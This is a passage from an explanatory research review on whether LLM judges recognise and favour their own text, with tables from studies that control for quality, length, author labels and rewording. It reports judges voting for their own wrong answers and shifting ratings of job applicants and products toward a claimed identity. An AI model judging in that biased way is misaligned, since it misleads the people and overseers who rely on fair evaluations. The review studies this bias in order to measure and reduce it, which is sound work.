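The intervals are probably too narrow for all the evaluators. They allow for chance in each evaluator's results, but not for the evaluators all facing the same rivals. One rival whose answers were unusually poor for its Arena score would raise every evaluator's accuracy.

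Arena scores are also only a rough guide to quality on any one kind of task. This matters a lot for a single row of the table but much less for the mean. If the models prefer the same texts and one of them writes better than expected from its Arena score, its rivals lose whatever it gains when they judge the same pairs. Shared taste alone would therefore give a mean near 0.5, even if Arena scores measured quality poorly.

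The mean could still be too high. As explained earlier, two models' accuracies can add up to more than 1 simply because the weaker one is the less consistent judge. This should matter least for evaluators in the middle of the range, which faced stronger and weaker rivals about equally often. For the 14 evaluators within 45 points of the panel's average Arena score, the mean is 0.57 and the median is 0.55. So most of these models seem to favor their own text slightly, and a few favor it strongly. Qwen 3.0 80B shows the clearest preference, at 0.784 without written reasoning and 0.721 with it.

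The models rank quite differently when they judge one text at a time. Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro drop almost to chance, which may only mean that they accept or reject nearly everything. GPT 4.1's result is harder to explain because it does better with one text than with a pair. In Davidson and colleagues' scoring model, an evaluator that gets 53% of pairs right would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on single texts with the best possible cutoff. GPT 4.1 reached 0.60, which would correspond to about 64% on pairs. The paired format may be hiding part of its ability, perhaps through position bias.

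Matching on Arena scores also changes the comparison between conversation formats. Before any correction, models typically did worse when the texts appeared in assistant tags, as their own earlier turns. But for the 12 evaluators with estimates in both formats, equal-quality accuracy on pairs averages 0.60 with assistant tags and 0.58 with user tags. Much of the difference comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores 0.69 with assistant tags and 0.54 with user tags. It might be comparing the text with what it would have said in that position, but one model's result is weak evidence for that.

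### Using only closely matched rivals

The fitted line uses every rival, including some far too strong or too weak for a fair comparison. St. Amand and colleagues also looked at only the pairs of models within 20 Arena points of each other. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes, so preferring the better answer should do little to help a model pick its own.

In the full data, stronger evaluators were more accurate. The correlation between an evaluator's Arena score and its accuracy on pairs ranged from 0.58 to 0.80, depending on the kind of task. Among the closely matched models, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.27.

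The drop in correlation suggests that strong models mostly did better because they had more weak rivals to beat. It doesn't show that self-recognition disappeared, because the correlation would also be zero if every model picked its own text 70% of the time against equal rivals. Some models stayed above chance against close rivals, and Qwen 3.0 80B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B did best.

Few comparisons pass this filter. Llama 3.1 8B has no rival within 20 points, and Llama 3.1 70B has only one, Qwen 2.5 72B. With single texts, the correlations range from −0.47 on summaries to 0.48 on code, which looks more like noise than a pattern.

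Many of the surviving pairs also come from the same developer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's closest rivals include Claude Opus 4.1. Two Claude models may write so much alike that even a model that is good at recognizing its own style can't tell them apart. Close matching therefore makes the test harder for a reason unrelated to quality.

### Matching length and style

Ackerman and Panickssery controlled for length in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024, revised 2025). Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model, summarized news stories, worked on Wikipedia articles and continued passages of text. It then had to pick its own text over one by a person or another model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2.

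The model did surprisingly well at first, but Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that its texts were often longer than the others. On one set of news stories, its summaries were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones and 1.6 times as long as GPT-3.5's. To control for length, they tried keeping only texts that were already equally long, and also tried trimming every text to a fixed number of characters, so that a missing ending couldn't give one away. The two methods gave similar results.

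When the texts were trimmed to equal length, the model largely lost its ability to tell its own text from that of other chat models. It could still tell its text from human text, usually less well than before, though it improved on the Wikipedia task. The human texts there were longer than the model's, and before trimming the model had wrongly claimed the longer texts as its own.

The base version of the model, not trained as a chat assistant, failed the test. Before trimming, it did even worse on the news summaries because it attributed the longer text to someone else. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model had learned in training that it writes at length. If so, length would be part of its self-knowledge, and trimming would have removed real recognition. But a chat model with only a preference for longer answers would behave the same way, and the experiment can't distinguish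 between these explanations.

The model also did better than chance when given only one text at a time. Ackerman and Panickssery compared the probability it assigned to "yes" for its own text and for a person's, so a general tendency to answer "no" couldn't hide an ability to tell them apart. For three of the four kinds of text, the probability of "yes" was higher for the model's own text in 57% to 66% of cases. The base version scored between 48% and 50%. This is decent evidence that the model can recognize the way chat models write, but a weaker test of whether it can recognize its own writing.

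They found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks its claims of authorship. Strengthening this direction could make the model claim to have written almost any text, while removing it reduced the share of texts the model claimed from about half to under 30%.

In code, Barkhordar and Thapa removed other cues as well as length. They stripped out comments, docstrings and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects), renamed the local variables v0, v1 and so on, and standardized the layout. The programs still passed the same tests. The table shows accuracy before and after these changes for the four pairings in which models had to find their own code.

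| Evaluator | Rival | Original code | Stripped code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5% | 56.5% |

Only Claude Haiku's result still differs reliably from chance. Haiku kept claiming the longer solution as its own, and that solution was usually GPT-5's. GPT-5 seems to have relied more on documentation than on length, because it no longer picked out its own code once the documentation was stripped, even though that code was still longer than Grok's in most pairs.

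The stripped code still contained plenty of evidence about its author. A simple classifier, trained on short runs of characters, identified the author in 93% to 96% of pairs that included GPT-5's code. The models didn't use that evidence when asked. But each comparison had only a couple of hundred pairs, and some of the intervals reach 14 points from chance, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large remaining ability to recognize their own code.

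Documentation is ambiguous in the same way as length, because it is both a habit of GPT-5's and a mark of careful work. If GPT-5 claimed documented code because it knows that it documents everything, stripping the documentation removed the cue it was using to recognize its own code. A score that falls to chance shows that GPT-5 relied on documentation, but not whether it took documentation as a sign of quality or of its own authorship.

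Measuring a model's confidence instead of asking it who wrote a text partly avoids this problem. G. and Lindsey had five models all write as pirates, or all as scientists, and then measured how confident each model was while reading its own answers and the others'. Each was still most confident on its own text, so some trace of authorship survives when models write as the same character. As noted earlier, though, a model may react to such a trace and still not use it when asked who wrote the text.

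### Matching one answer at a time

Arena scores rate models rather than individual answers. When answers are clearly right or wrong, researchers can match them individually. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* does this by comparing a judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers.

Models can still disagree about which solution is better when both are equally correct. Barkhordar and Thapa asked models to choose the better of two solutions without telling them who wrote either. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time. Judging the same pairs, DeepSeek-V3 chose Claude Haiku's solution 64.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 63.4% of the time. The 11-point gap between Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 was no smaller when both solutions passed the tests or both failed.

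This comparison cancels out any preference the judges share, but not one that only Claude Haiku has. Claude Haiku seems to have an unusually strong preference for documented code. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, it picked that one 84% of the time. It also picked the documented solution in 76% of such cases when comparing Gemini's code with DeepSeek's, where it had no work of its own to favor.

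Finding equally good answers to open-ended questions requires rating them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score, from 0 to 10, 2,000 answers by 20 other models. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar.

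This is a much closer match than two similar Arena scores provide. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of the pairs, even though Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard cases. But the two scorers disagreed about the same answer by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the difference allowed within a pair, so many of the "equal" pairs are probably not quite equal, even by the scorers' own standards.

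Yang and colleagues used these pairs to study which answers judges prefer, and they tried to correct for each judge's taste in style. They measured how often a judge picked a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own, and subtracted that rate from how often it picked its own. But their baseline counts every pair twice, once for each answer, so a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders on 80% of pairs gets a baseline of 0.4, whatever style it likes. The correction therefore accounts for position bias but not for the judge's own taste in style.

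The same limit applies to every method so far that matches answers on quality. Arena voters, automatic tests and outside scorers can only establish that two answers are equally good by some public standard, so a model may still prefer one of them as a matter of private taste. The equal-quality accuracies above 0.5 that St. Amand and colleagues found are therefore good evidence that models favor their own text, but they don't show that the models recognized it.

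### Matching on the evaluator's own taste

To rule out the evaluator's own taste as an explanation, researchers would have to match answers by how highly the evaluator itself rates them. Several models would first answer the same prompts. Each evaluator would then rate its own answers and its rivals' several times, in fresh conversations that never mention authorship. The researchers would keep the pairs in which the evaluator gave its own answer and a rival's the same average rating, then ask it in a new conversation which one it wrote. An evaluator that claims whichever answer it prefers should score 0.5 on these pairs, whatever its preferences are.

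One rating per answer would not be enough to identify tied pairs. Suppose that an evaluator can't recognize its own text but prefers its own answers by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across pairs. Suppose also that each comparison of its ratings for two answers, and its choice when asked about authorship, carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a pair looks tied, noise has probably hidden a real preference for the evaluator's own answer. After n rounds of ratings, the evaluator still prefers its own answers by an average of 1/(n + 1) points in the pairs that look tied.

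| Rounds of ratings | Hidden advantage | Accuracy without any recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 57% |
| 16 | 0.06 | 52% |

Even with four rounds, the false signal is as large as 0.57, the average for the mid-range evaluators above. Outside ratings have the same weakness when one model's answers really are better on average.

Equal liking doesn't rule out other cues, such as length. Researchers could measure their influence by including pairs in which neither answer is the evaluator's, and asking it which one it wrote anyway. (The prompt would have to be untrue for those pairs.) They could then fit all the verdicts together:

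P(claims the first text) = Φ(a × liking + b × length + r × own).

Here "liking" and "length" are the differences between the first text and the second. "Own" is 1 if the evaluator wrote the first text, −1 if it wrote the second and 0 if it wrote neither. The pairs by other authors give a and b, the effects of liking and length on the evaluator's choice when neither text is its own. The remaining tendency to choose its own text is r. It would be worth also reporting r estimated without the length term, since a model that knows it writes long texts may use length to recognize itself.

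The study should use many models. For an experiment on which texts models prefer, Żatuchin calculated the chance of detecting a five-point bonus for a model's own text. With five models and 200 choices for each combination of writer and judge, the chance was 66%. Increasing the choices to 3,000 per combination raised it only to 85%, while using eight models with 200 choices per combination raised it to 86%. More choices reduce the random error in each combination, but only more models average out the quirks of particular pairs.

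This design would probably underestimate recognition, as would the test that keeps only the pairs where a model prefers the rival's text. If a model likes an answer more because it recognizes the answer as its own, the matched pairs would often exclude that answer.

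## Does recognising its own text make a judge favour it?

When a judge labels a text as its own and also prefers it, the label may have caused the preference, the preference may have caused the label, or something else, such as length, may have caused both. To find out, researchers have to change one of the two and see whether the other changes, because matching answers for quality can't show the direction of causation.

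Most of these experiments test a claim by Panickssery and colleagues that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. An ideal experiment would change only the judge's belief about who wrote a text, without changing the text or the judge's taste. The experiments so far approximate this by training judges to claim certain texts as their own, labeling texts with an author, or rewording texts to hide who wrote them.

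### Training judges on their own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote one-sentence summaries for the first collection and three or four short lines of highlights for the second. Each article also came with a human-written summary. Each model then judged pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. In separate prompts, the researchers asked which summary the model had written and which it preferred. The score is the probability that the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders, so 0.5 means it leaned towards neither.

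The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, continuing their training on a small set of examples. Each example showed two summaries and the correct answer to the authorship question. No example asked which summary was better. The researchers trained the models on 500 articles from one collection and tested them on the remaining 500 and on the other collection. If recognition causes preference, a judge that gets better at recognising its own summaries should also choose them more often as the better ones.

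GPT-3.5 did shift. The table also shows three control versions of GPT-3.5: one trained to pick the longer summary, one to pick the summary with more vowels, and one to pick the more readable summary.

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | One sentence: wrote | One sentence: prefers | Highlights: wrote | Highlights: prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
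| Its own one-sentence summaries | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Its own highlights | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The longer highlights | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The highlights with more vowels | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The more readable highlights | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Training on one kind of summary raised both scores on the other kind too. Even two training examples moved the one-sentence scores slightly, to 0.63 and 0.62. When the researchers plotted recognition against preference for all their models, trained and untrained, the points fell near a straight line.

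After training on one-sentence summaries, Llama 2's average recognition score on new ones was 0.45, a little below chance. But by a separate count, it chose correctly in both orders on 65% of the pairs and wrongly in both on only 8%. These results are difficult to reconcile, so the paper's argument depends mostly on GPT-3.5. The researchers didn't fine-tune GPT-4, the only judge that recognized its text fairly well without training.

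### What the control models learned

The self-recognition and self-preference scores may both reflect how good the judge thinks the summaries are. GPT-4 scored highest on both before any fine-tuning, and human raters also liked its summaries best.

Panickssery and colleagues answered one version of this objection, that training improves a model's writing and the model then rightly prefers it. They had judges compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the original models. Excluding the training runs that damaged the writing, the average preference for the fine-tuned models' summaries was 0.46, slightly below an even split. So better writing doesn't explain the stronger self-preference.

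That reply doesn't address the possibility that training changed the judge's preferences. GPT-3.5 may have learned to value whatever is typical of its own summaries, and it would then pick them whichever question it was asked. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) raises a similar worry about judges without this training, which may favor their own text only because they write in the style they prefer.

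The control models illustrate this worry. Learning to compare lengths shouldn't affect GPT-3.5's ability to recognize its own writing. But on the highlights, the scores of the version that learned to pick the longer text fell from 0.48 to 0.17 on the authorship question and from 0.43 to 0.19 on the preference question. Presumably it kept picking the longer text for both questions, and its own highlights were usually shorter. The version that learned to count vowels did almost the same.

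Panickssery and colleagues included these controls to check that fine-tuning as such wasn't distorting the results, and they count it in their favor that the controls fall on the same line. It seems to count against them. The two prompts share their layout, much of their wording and the instruction to answer "1" or "2". A model that has learned one rule for such prompts will probably apply it to both, and its two scores will then match whether the rule concerns authorship, length or vowels. (Two more controls learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. GPT-3.5 could hardly have missed the line after that, since both habits give a score of 0.5 on any question.)

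The simpler explanation for GPT-3.5's preference is that it had just learned to pick the longer text. It's still possible that learning about length changed which text it took to be its own, and that its preference followed from that.

### Teaching a judge to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B, and each learned to label its own answers as its own. After this training, the rate at which the models picked their own answer as the better of two rose by a median of 0.25. When the models instead judged whether a single answer met their standards, the median rise was 0.07.

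They also used the trained models as judges in AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test with 805 instructions. Each judge ranked its own answers among those of the other models. The answers came from the models before this training, so only the judge changed. A rise of one rank means the judge placed its own answers ahead of one more rival, on average, than before training.

In a further experiment, GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim Qwen's answers as its own, and Qwen learned to claim those of GPT-OSS 120B, a larger version of GPT-OSS 20B.

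| Model | Learned to claim text by | Change in how often it prefers that text in pairs | Change in that text's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | +0.31 | Down in 5 of 7 training conditions |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Itself | +0.05 | Up 0.76 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | Itself | +0.47 | Up 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B | +0.52 | Up 1.14 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | GPT-OSS 120B | +0.08 | Up 0.33 |

The last two columns don't match on which models changed. Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own text much more often in pairs but mostly ranked it lower. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that this is noise, or that such a small model has trouble carrying a choice between two answers over to a ranking. GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own text much higher but preferred it barely more often in pairs. Part of the mismatch may arise because the pairs column averages several kinds of training, while the rank gains come from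 the kind that had the largest effect.

The redirected training is better evidence than the ordinary kind because it separates the effect of claiming a text from other reasons a model might favour it. When GPT-OSS 20B is trained to claim its own answers, those answers are also the ones it wrote, the most predictable to it and the most likely to match its existing preferences. Any of these could explain why the answers move up in its rankings, and training might only have brought out a preference it already had. None of these explanations applies when it is trained to claim Qwen's answers instead. Qwen's answers still rose by 1.14 ranks, so the model's preference shifted towards the text it was trained to claim.

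It would help to know how much GPT-OSS 20B's preference for Qwen's text changed when it learned to recognise its own. If training makes a judge more sensitive to quality in general, and Qwen's answers are good, that preference might have increased anyway.

The control models are still a problem, because GPT-OSS 20B learned to give a certain reply when it saw text that looked like Qwen's, and it may have carried that habit into the judging task without recognising the text as its own. This is less likely than it was for GPT-3.5, since ranking several answers is a different task from choosing between two. But the effect was largest when the training prompt most resembled the judging task. When the models were trained on single texts, the gains from claiming their own text fell to 0.14 ranks for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.37 for Qwen. Training on the models' own earlier turns or on other kinds of task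 gave weaker and less consistent results.

A simple control would be to train GPT-OSS 20B on the same pairs but ask "Which response did Qwen write?" If its preference for Qwen's text rose just as much, the belief "I wrote this" would not explain the increase.

Even a clean result wouldn't show that ordinary judges work this way, because training can create a connection between claiming a text and liking it, or strengthen one that was too weak to matter. The three models went through their small training sets twenty times, on a question that judges are rarely asked. An untrained judge may not recognise its own text, or may recognise it without this affecting its judgement. The training results do show that the bias is easy to produce, and St. Amand and colleagues warn that a model could pick it up by accident while its developers train it on something related.

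### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by giving untrained judges the same text under two different author labels. The quality of the text stays the same, so only the judge's information about the author changes.

Panickssery and colleagues added the author's name in brackets after each summary, then swapped the names. These are the judges' preference scores for the summaries they had actually written.

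| Summaries and names shown | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, true names | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| One sentence, swapped names | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Highlights, true names | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Highlights, swapped names | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

Swapping the names on the one-sentence summaries reversed GPT-4's preference and, more weakly, GPT-3.5's. Swapping them on the highlights made little difference. GPT-4 still strongly preferred its own highlights when they were labelled as someone else's, so something in the text outweighed the name. Oddly, Llama 2's preference for its own text was about 0.51 without names and rose when names were added, whether they were correct or swapped.

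A name also carries a reputation. GPT-4 may have chosen the summary labelled with GPT-4's name because its training data describe GPT-4 as a good model, and another judge might have done the same. Judges also don't always favour texts that carry their own name. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored texts 0.28 higher on average when they carried a rival's name, while Gemini scored them 0.18 lower. The size of the effect depended heavily on the document, and Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher under rival names.

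A judge may not even recognise its own name as its own. Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which gives the model no information about its identity. When they asked which version of Claude it was, it readily answered that it was Claude 2.0. They then gave it lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to write "GPT" or a rival's name next to each. It showed no preference for "GPT". With a one-line instruction identifying it as ChatGPT, it favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" on 94% of the words, compared with 0.2% when the instruction identified it as Gemini.

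Most other models in these experiments also shifted toward whichever identity they had just been given, and instructions to be neutral barely weakened the effect. The effect extended to practical decisions. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job applicants and software products, in 20 of 24 tests they gave higher ratings to the option that praised or used the model they had been told they were. The models never judged their own writing, so these results can't show that recognition leads to preference, but they suggest that a belief about identity, even a false one, is enough to shift a model's evaluations.

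*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* leaves out model names so that reputation can't affect the ratings. Ten models released in 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models wrote nothing, so a judge had no prose style to recognise or favour. They then rated the sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

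The researchers first collected ratings without labels. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own sets with 40 by other models that it had rated about equally. They then showed the judge each set twice more, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets with that label and barely changed the rest. GPT-5.5 did the opposite, lowering its scores for sets labelled as another model's. Six judges both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other.

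A follow-up used research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in one style. The "own" label similarly raised the overall score, by 0.20 on a ten-point scale. Judges rated proposals with this label as more novel and exciting but slightly less feasible. Simple favouritism should have raised all the scores, so the label may also change what a judge expects the text to be like.

This is the best evidence so far that a belief about authorship can change an untrained judge's verdict. But the researchers supplied the belief. The phrase "your own selection" invites the judge to use that fact, which ordinary judging prompts don't do. The recognition hypothesis also requires judges to form the belief from the text alone.

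The ratings without labels bear on that second step. A simple classifier could identify which model had picked a set about half the time, compared with a tenth of the time by guessing, so the sets did contain a trace of who had picked them. But the judges showed no overall preference for their own sets after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and each judge's strictness. The researchers suspect that the trace was too faint for the judges to notice. They didn't ask the judges which sets were theirs, so it's unclear whether the judges failed to recognise their own sets or recognised them but didn't rate them differently as a result.

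### Rewording the text to hide its author

Rewording a judge's text tests the role of recognition, which labels bypass. If judges favor their own text because they recognize it, disguising the text should weaken the preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages, where each answer gave a choice and a short reason for it. (Feng is also an author of both training studies.) They took pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, and had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

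After this small edit, judges claimed their own answers less often and chose the correct rival more often. To check whether the edit had made the answers worse, the researchers had the same judges compare two answers by other models, and similar edits changed their verdicts much less. Thirty people also compared 500 answers before and after the edit and found no difference in quality.

Those checks cover quality that other readers can see, but the edited answer may still be worse by the judge's own standards. Replacing two of a model's words with synonyms makes the text less predictable to that model in particular, and Wataoka and colleagues found that most judges rate predictable text more highly. The edit could therefore make an answer less attractive to the judge that wrote it, even if the judge didn't know whose it was. So the synonyms probably change both whether the judge recognises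 its answer and how good the answer seems to it.

The results for four extra judges give some reason to think that recognition doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own text. "Correct" is how often the judge chose the right answer over its own wrong one, and "recognized" is how often it identified its own answer.

| Judge | Correct: before | Correct: after | Recognized: before | Recognized: after |
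|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

If a judge stopped choosing its own answer only in pairs where the edit kept it from recognizing that answer, its share of correct verdicts could rise by at most about as much as its recognition fell. This could explain the results for GPT-OSS 20B and GLM-4.5-Air if nearly every lost recognition also changed a verdict. It can't explain the results for Kimi K2, whose share of correct verdicts rose three times as much as its recognition fell, or for Mistral Small, whose share rose almost six times as much.

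The comparison is rough because the recognition figures seem to cover more pairs than those where the judge was wrong, and because a judge's confidence that it wrote a text might fall without changing its yes-or-no verdict. But Mistral Small hardly ever identified its own answers to begin with, so its recognition rate could not have fallen much.

(The edits didn't help everywhere. A judge that likes its own answers less will do better when they are wrong and worse when they are right. Over both kinds of pair together, six of nine judges became more accurate, and DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.8 percentage points.)

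Mahbub and Feng also disguised code by having another model rewrite programs in a different idiom, keeping only the rewrites that gave the same outputs. Recognition mostly fell and the judges mostly became more accurate, but again the two didn't always change together. When Llama 3.3 70B judged its own faulty code against working code by GPT-3.5, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition stayed at about 14%. Those percentages correspond to only about 22 pairs, so this one case doesn't prove much.

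The stronger disguise, in which each judge paraphrased its rival's answer, did not hide authorship. Judges became better at identifying their own answers, apparently by choosing the one they agreed with, and more likely to prefer their own answers when these were wrong. Both increases fit the recognition hypothesis, but agreement could explain them equally well, because a judge that still agrees with its wrong answer will find the right one less convincing, whoever wrote it.

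To test whether judges favoured their own style or the answer they agreed with, the researchers swapped the explanations. The rival wrote the reason for the judge's wrong choice, and the judge wrote the reason for the rival's correct choice. The three stronger judges often switched to the choice that came with their own explanation. The two weaker judges shifted towards their original choice instead.

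The judges seem to prefer their own writing, sometimes even over their own opinion, but all five may instead have moved toward the better explanation, since stronger models write better explanations than weaker ones. When only the stronger models' explanations were used, the stronger judges still switched, but less often.

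## How much do judges favour their own answers once quality is controlled?

How often a judge votes for itself depends on how good its answers are and on which model's answers it compares them with. When Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, judged solutions to maths problems, it chose its own over those of the tiny Llama 3.2 1B 73.2% of the time. It chose its own over GPT-4o's only 15.8% of the time, because GPT-4o was right more often.

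These figures come from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Panickssery and colleagues' original experiment used summaries, which have no answer key, so Chen and colleagues chose tasks whose answers can be checked: 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and short programming problems with automatic tests (MBPP+). Eleven open models each judged their own answers against those of the same seven rivals, with each pair shown in both orders, and could declare a tie.

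### Deserved and illegitimate votes

An answer key splits a judge's votes for itself in two. Among pairs where exactly one answer is right, a vote for the judge's own answer is deserved if that answer is the right one and illegitimate if it is the wrong one. Chen and colleagues calculate

deserved share = votes for its own right answers / all its votes for itself, and
illegitimate rate = votes for its own wrong answers / all pairs where its own answer is wrong.

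On the maths problems, 97.3% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were deserved, yet its illegitimate rate was 86.2%. Both can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong, so its undeserved votes are a small share of the total. Suppose a judge's answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs. If the judge votes for itself in 90 of those 95, and in 4 of the 5 where its answer is wrong, then 90 of its 94 votes for itself (96%) are deserved, but its illegitimate rate is 4/5, or 80%.

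The deserved share is therefore a poor measure of fairness. A judge that always voted for itself would have a deserved share of 95% on these pairs, almost the same as the judge in the example. The illegitimate rate is more useful because it would be 100% for the judge that always voted for itself.

On maths and MMLU, the illegitimate rate tended to be higher for models that were better at the task. On maths, it rose from 57.5% for the smallest Qwen2.5 judge to 86.2% for the largest. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. A more mundane explanation is that a strong model gets the easy problems right, so its wrong answers come from problems where a wrong answer looks plausible, and it will probably make the same mistake when it judges.

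The 86.2% is also an average that counts every rival equally. Qwen2.5-72B always chose its own wrong solution over a correct one from any of five weaker rivals, but only about half the time when the correct one came from GPT-4o (53.3%) or Mistral Small (50.0%).

It is tempting to skip the split and just compare how often a judge votes for itself with how often it should. Let a be the share of pairs where its answer is the better one, L how often it votes for itself in those pairs, and I its illegitimate rate. Then

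votes for itself − a = (1 − a) × I − a × (1 − L).

With a = 0.8, L = 0.9 and I = 0.5, the judge votes for itself 82% of the time, when it should do so 80% of the time. The two-point difference understates its errors because the votes it wrongly gives itself are nearly offset by the cases where it fails to pick its own better answer.

The distinction between deserved and illegitimate votes for a model's own answers also matters when trying to correct the bias. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to stop Llama 3.1 8B from favouring its own summaries by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They used reference labels from three other models to judge which votes were deserved. One version of the pattern reversed 97% of the illegitimate votes, but it also reversed 87% of the deserved ones.

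### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. If it can't tell, it should choose a wrong answer about as often whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, estimates how often judges make this second kind of error and subtracts that from the illegitimate rate.

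They start with a problem that the judge J got wrong and a reference model R got right, and measure the probability that J votes for its own answer over R's, averaged over both orders. They then look for a third model K that also got the problem wrong. K's answer takes the place of J's, R's answer stays, and J votes again. The measure is

surplus = average of [P(J votes for J's wrong answer over R's) − P(J votes for K's wrong answer over R's)].

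If several other models failed the same problem, the second term averages over all of them. The judge has no answer of its own in that comparison, so it can't be favouring itself there.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments this way, including those by Chen and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues. The table shows some of the results. The paper reports the illegitimate rate and the surplus. Subtracting the surplus from the illegitimate rate gives the rate for other models' wrong answers.

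| Judge | Task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for others' wrong answers | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths (MATH500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths (MATH500) | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Code (MBPP+) | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General requests (AlpacaEval) | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
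| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

(Qwen2.5-72B's 54.1% is lower than the 86.2% above, probably because this paper averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts and doesn't weight the rivals equally.)

Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong maths solutions about a third of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong solutions, the baseline, slightly more often, so the rate is not evidence that it favours its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B had a surplus of 20 points over the baseline on the same benchmark, though from only 20 items. On code, Qwen2.5-72B had the largest surplus of the eleven judges but one of the lower illegitimate rates, so someone looking only at the uncorrected rates would have overlooked it.

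GPT-4's negative surplus is more likely to come from the choice of stand-ins than from a dislike of its own summaries. Summaries have no answer key, so GPT-5 decided which ones were worse than the reference summary. The stand-ins for GPT-4 were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer models. If their summaries were only slightly worse than the reference and GPT-4's were clearly worse, even a fair judge would show a negative surplus.

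The same weakness affects the other tasks to some degree, because a "wrong" answer can be anything from a slip in the last line to nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues checked that judges and their stand-ins were about equally good overall, and the two win rates correlated at 0.85 across judges and datasets. This gives more reason to trust the average than any single row.

### What the 10.4% means

According to Roytburg and colleagues, only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the baseline. This is easy to misread as a share of judges or verdicts, and the plain-language summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* on the conference website does speak of 89.6% of "instances". The figure actually matches a plain average over the paper's results of the surplus divided by the original rate. Qwen2.5-72B on maths contributes 20.0/54.1, or 37%, and Llama 3.1 8B contributes −4.7/32.9, or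 −14%. (The match works only without the four results on news summaries. With them the average would be 6.5%.)

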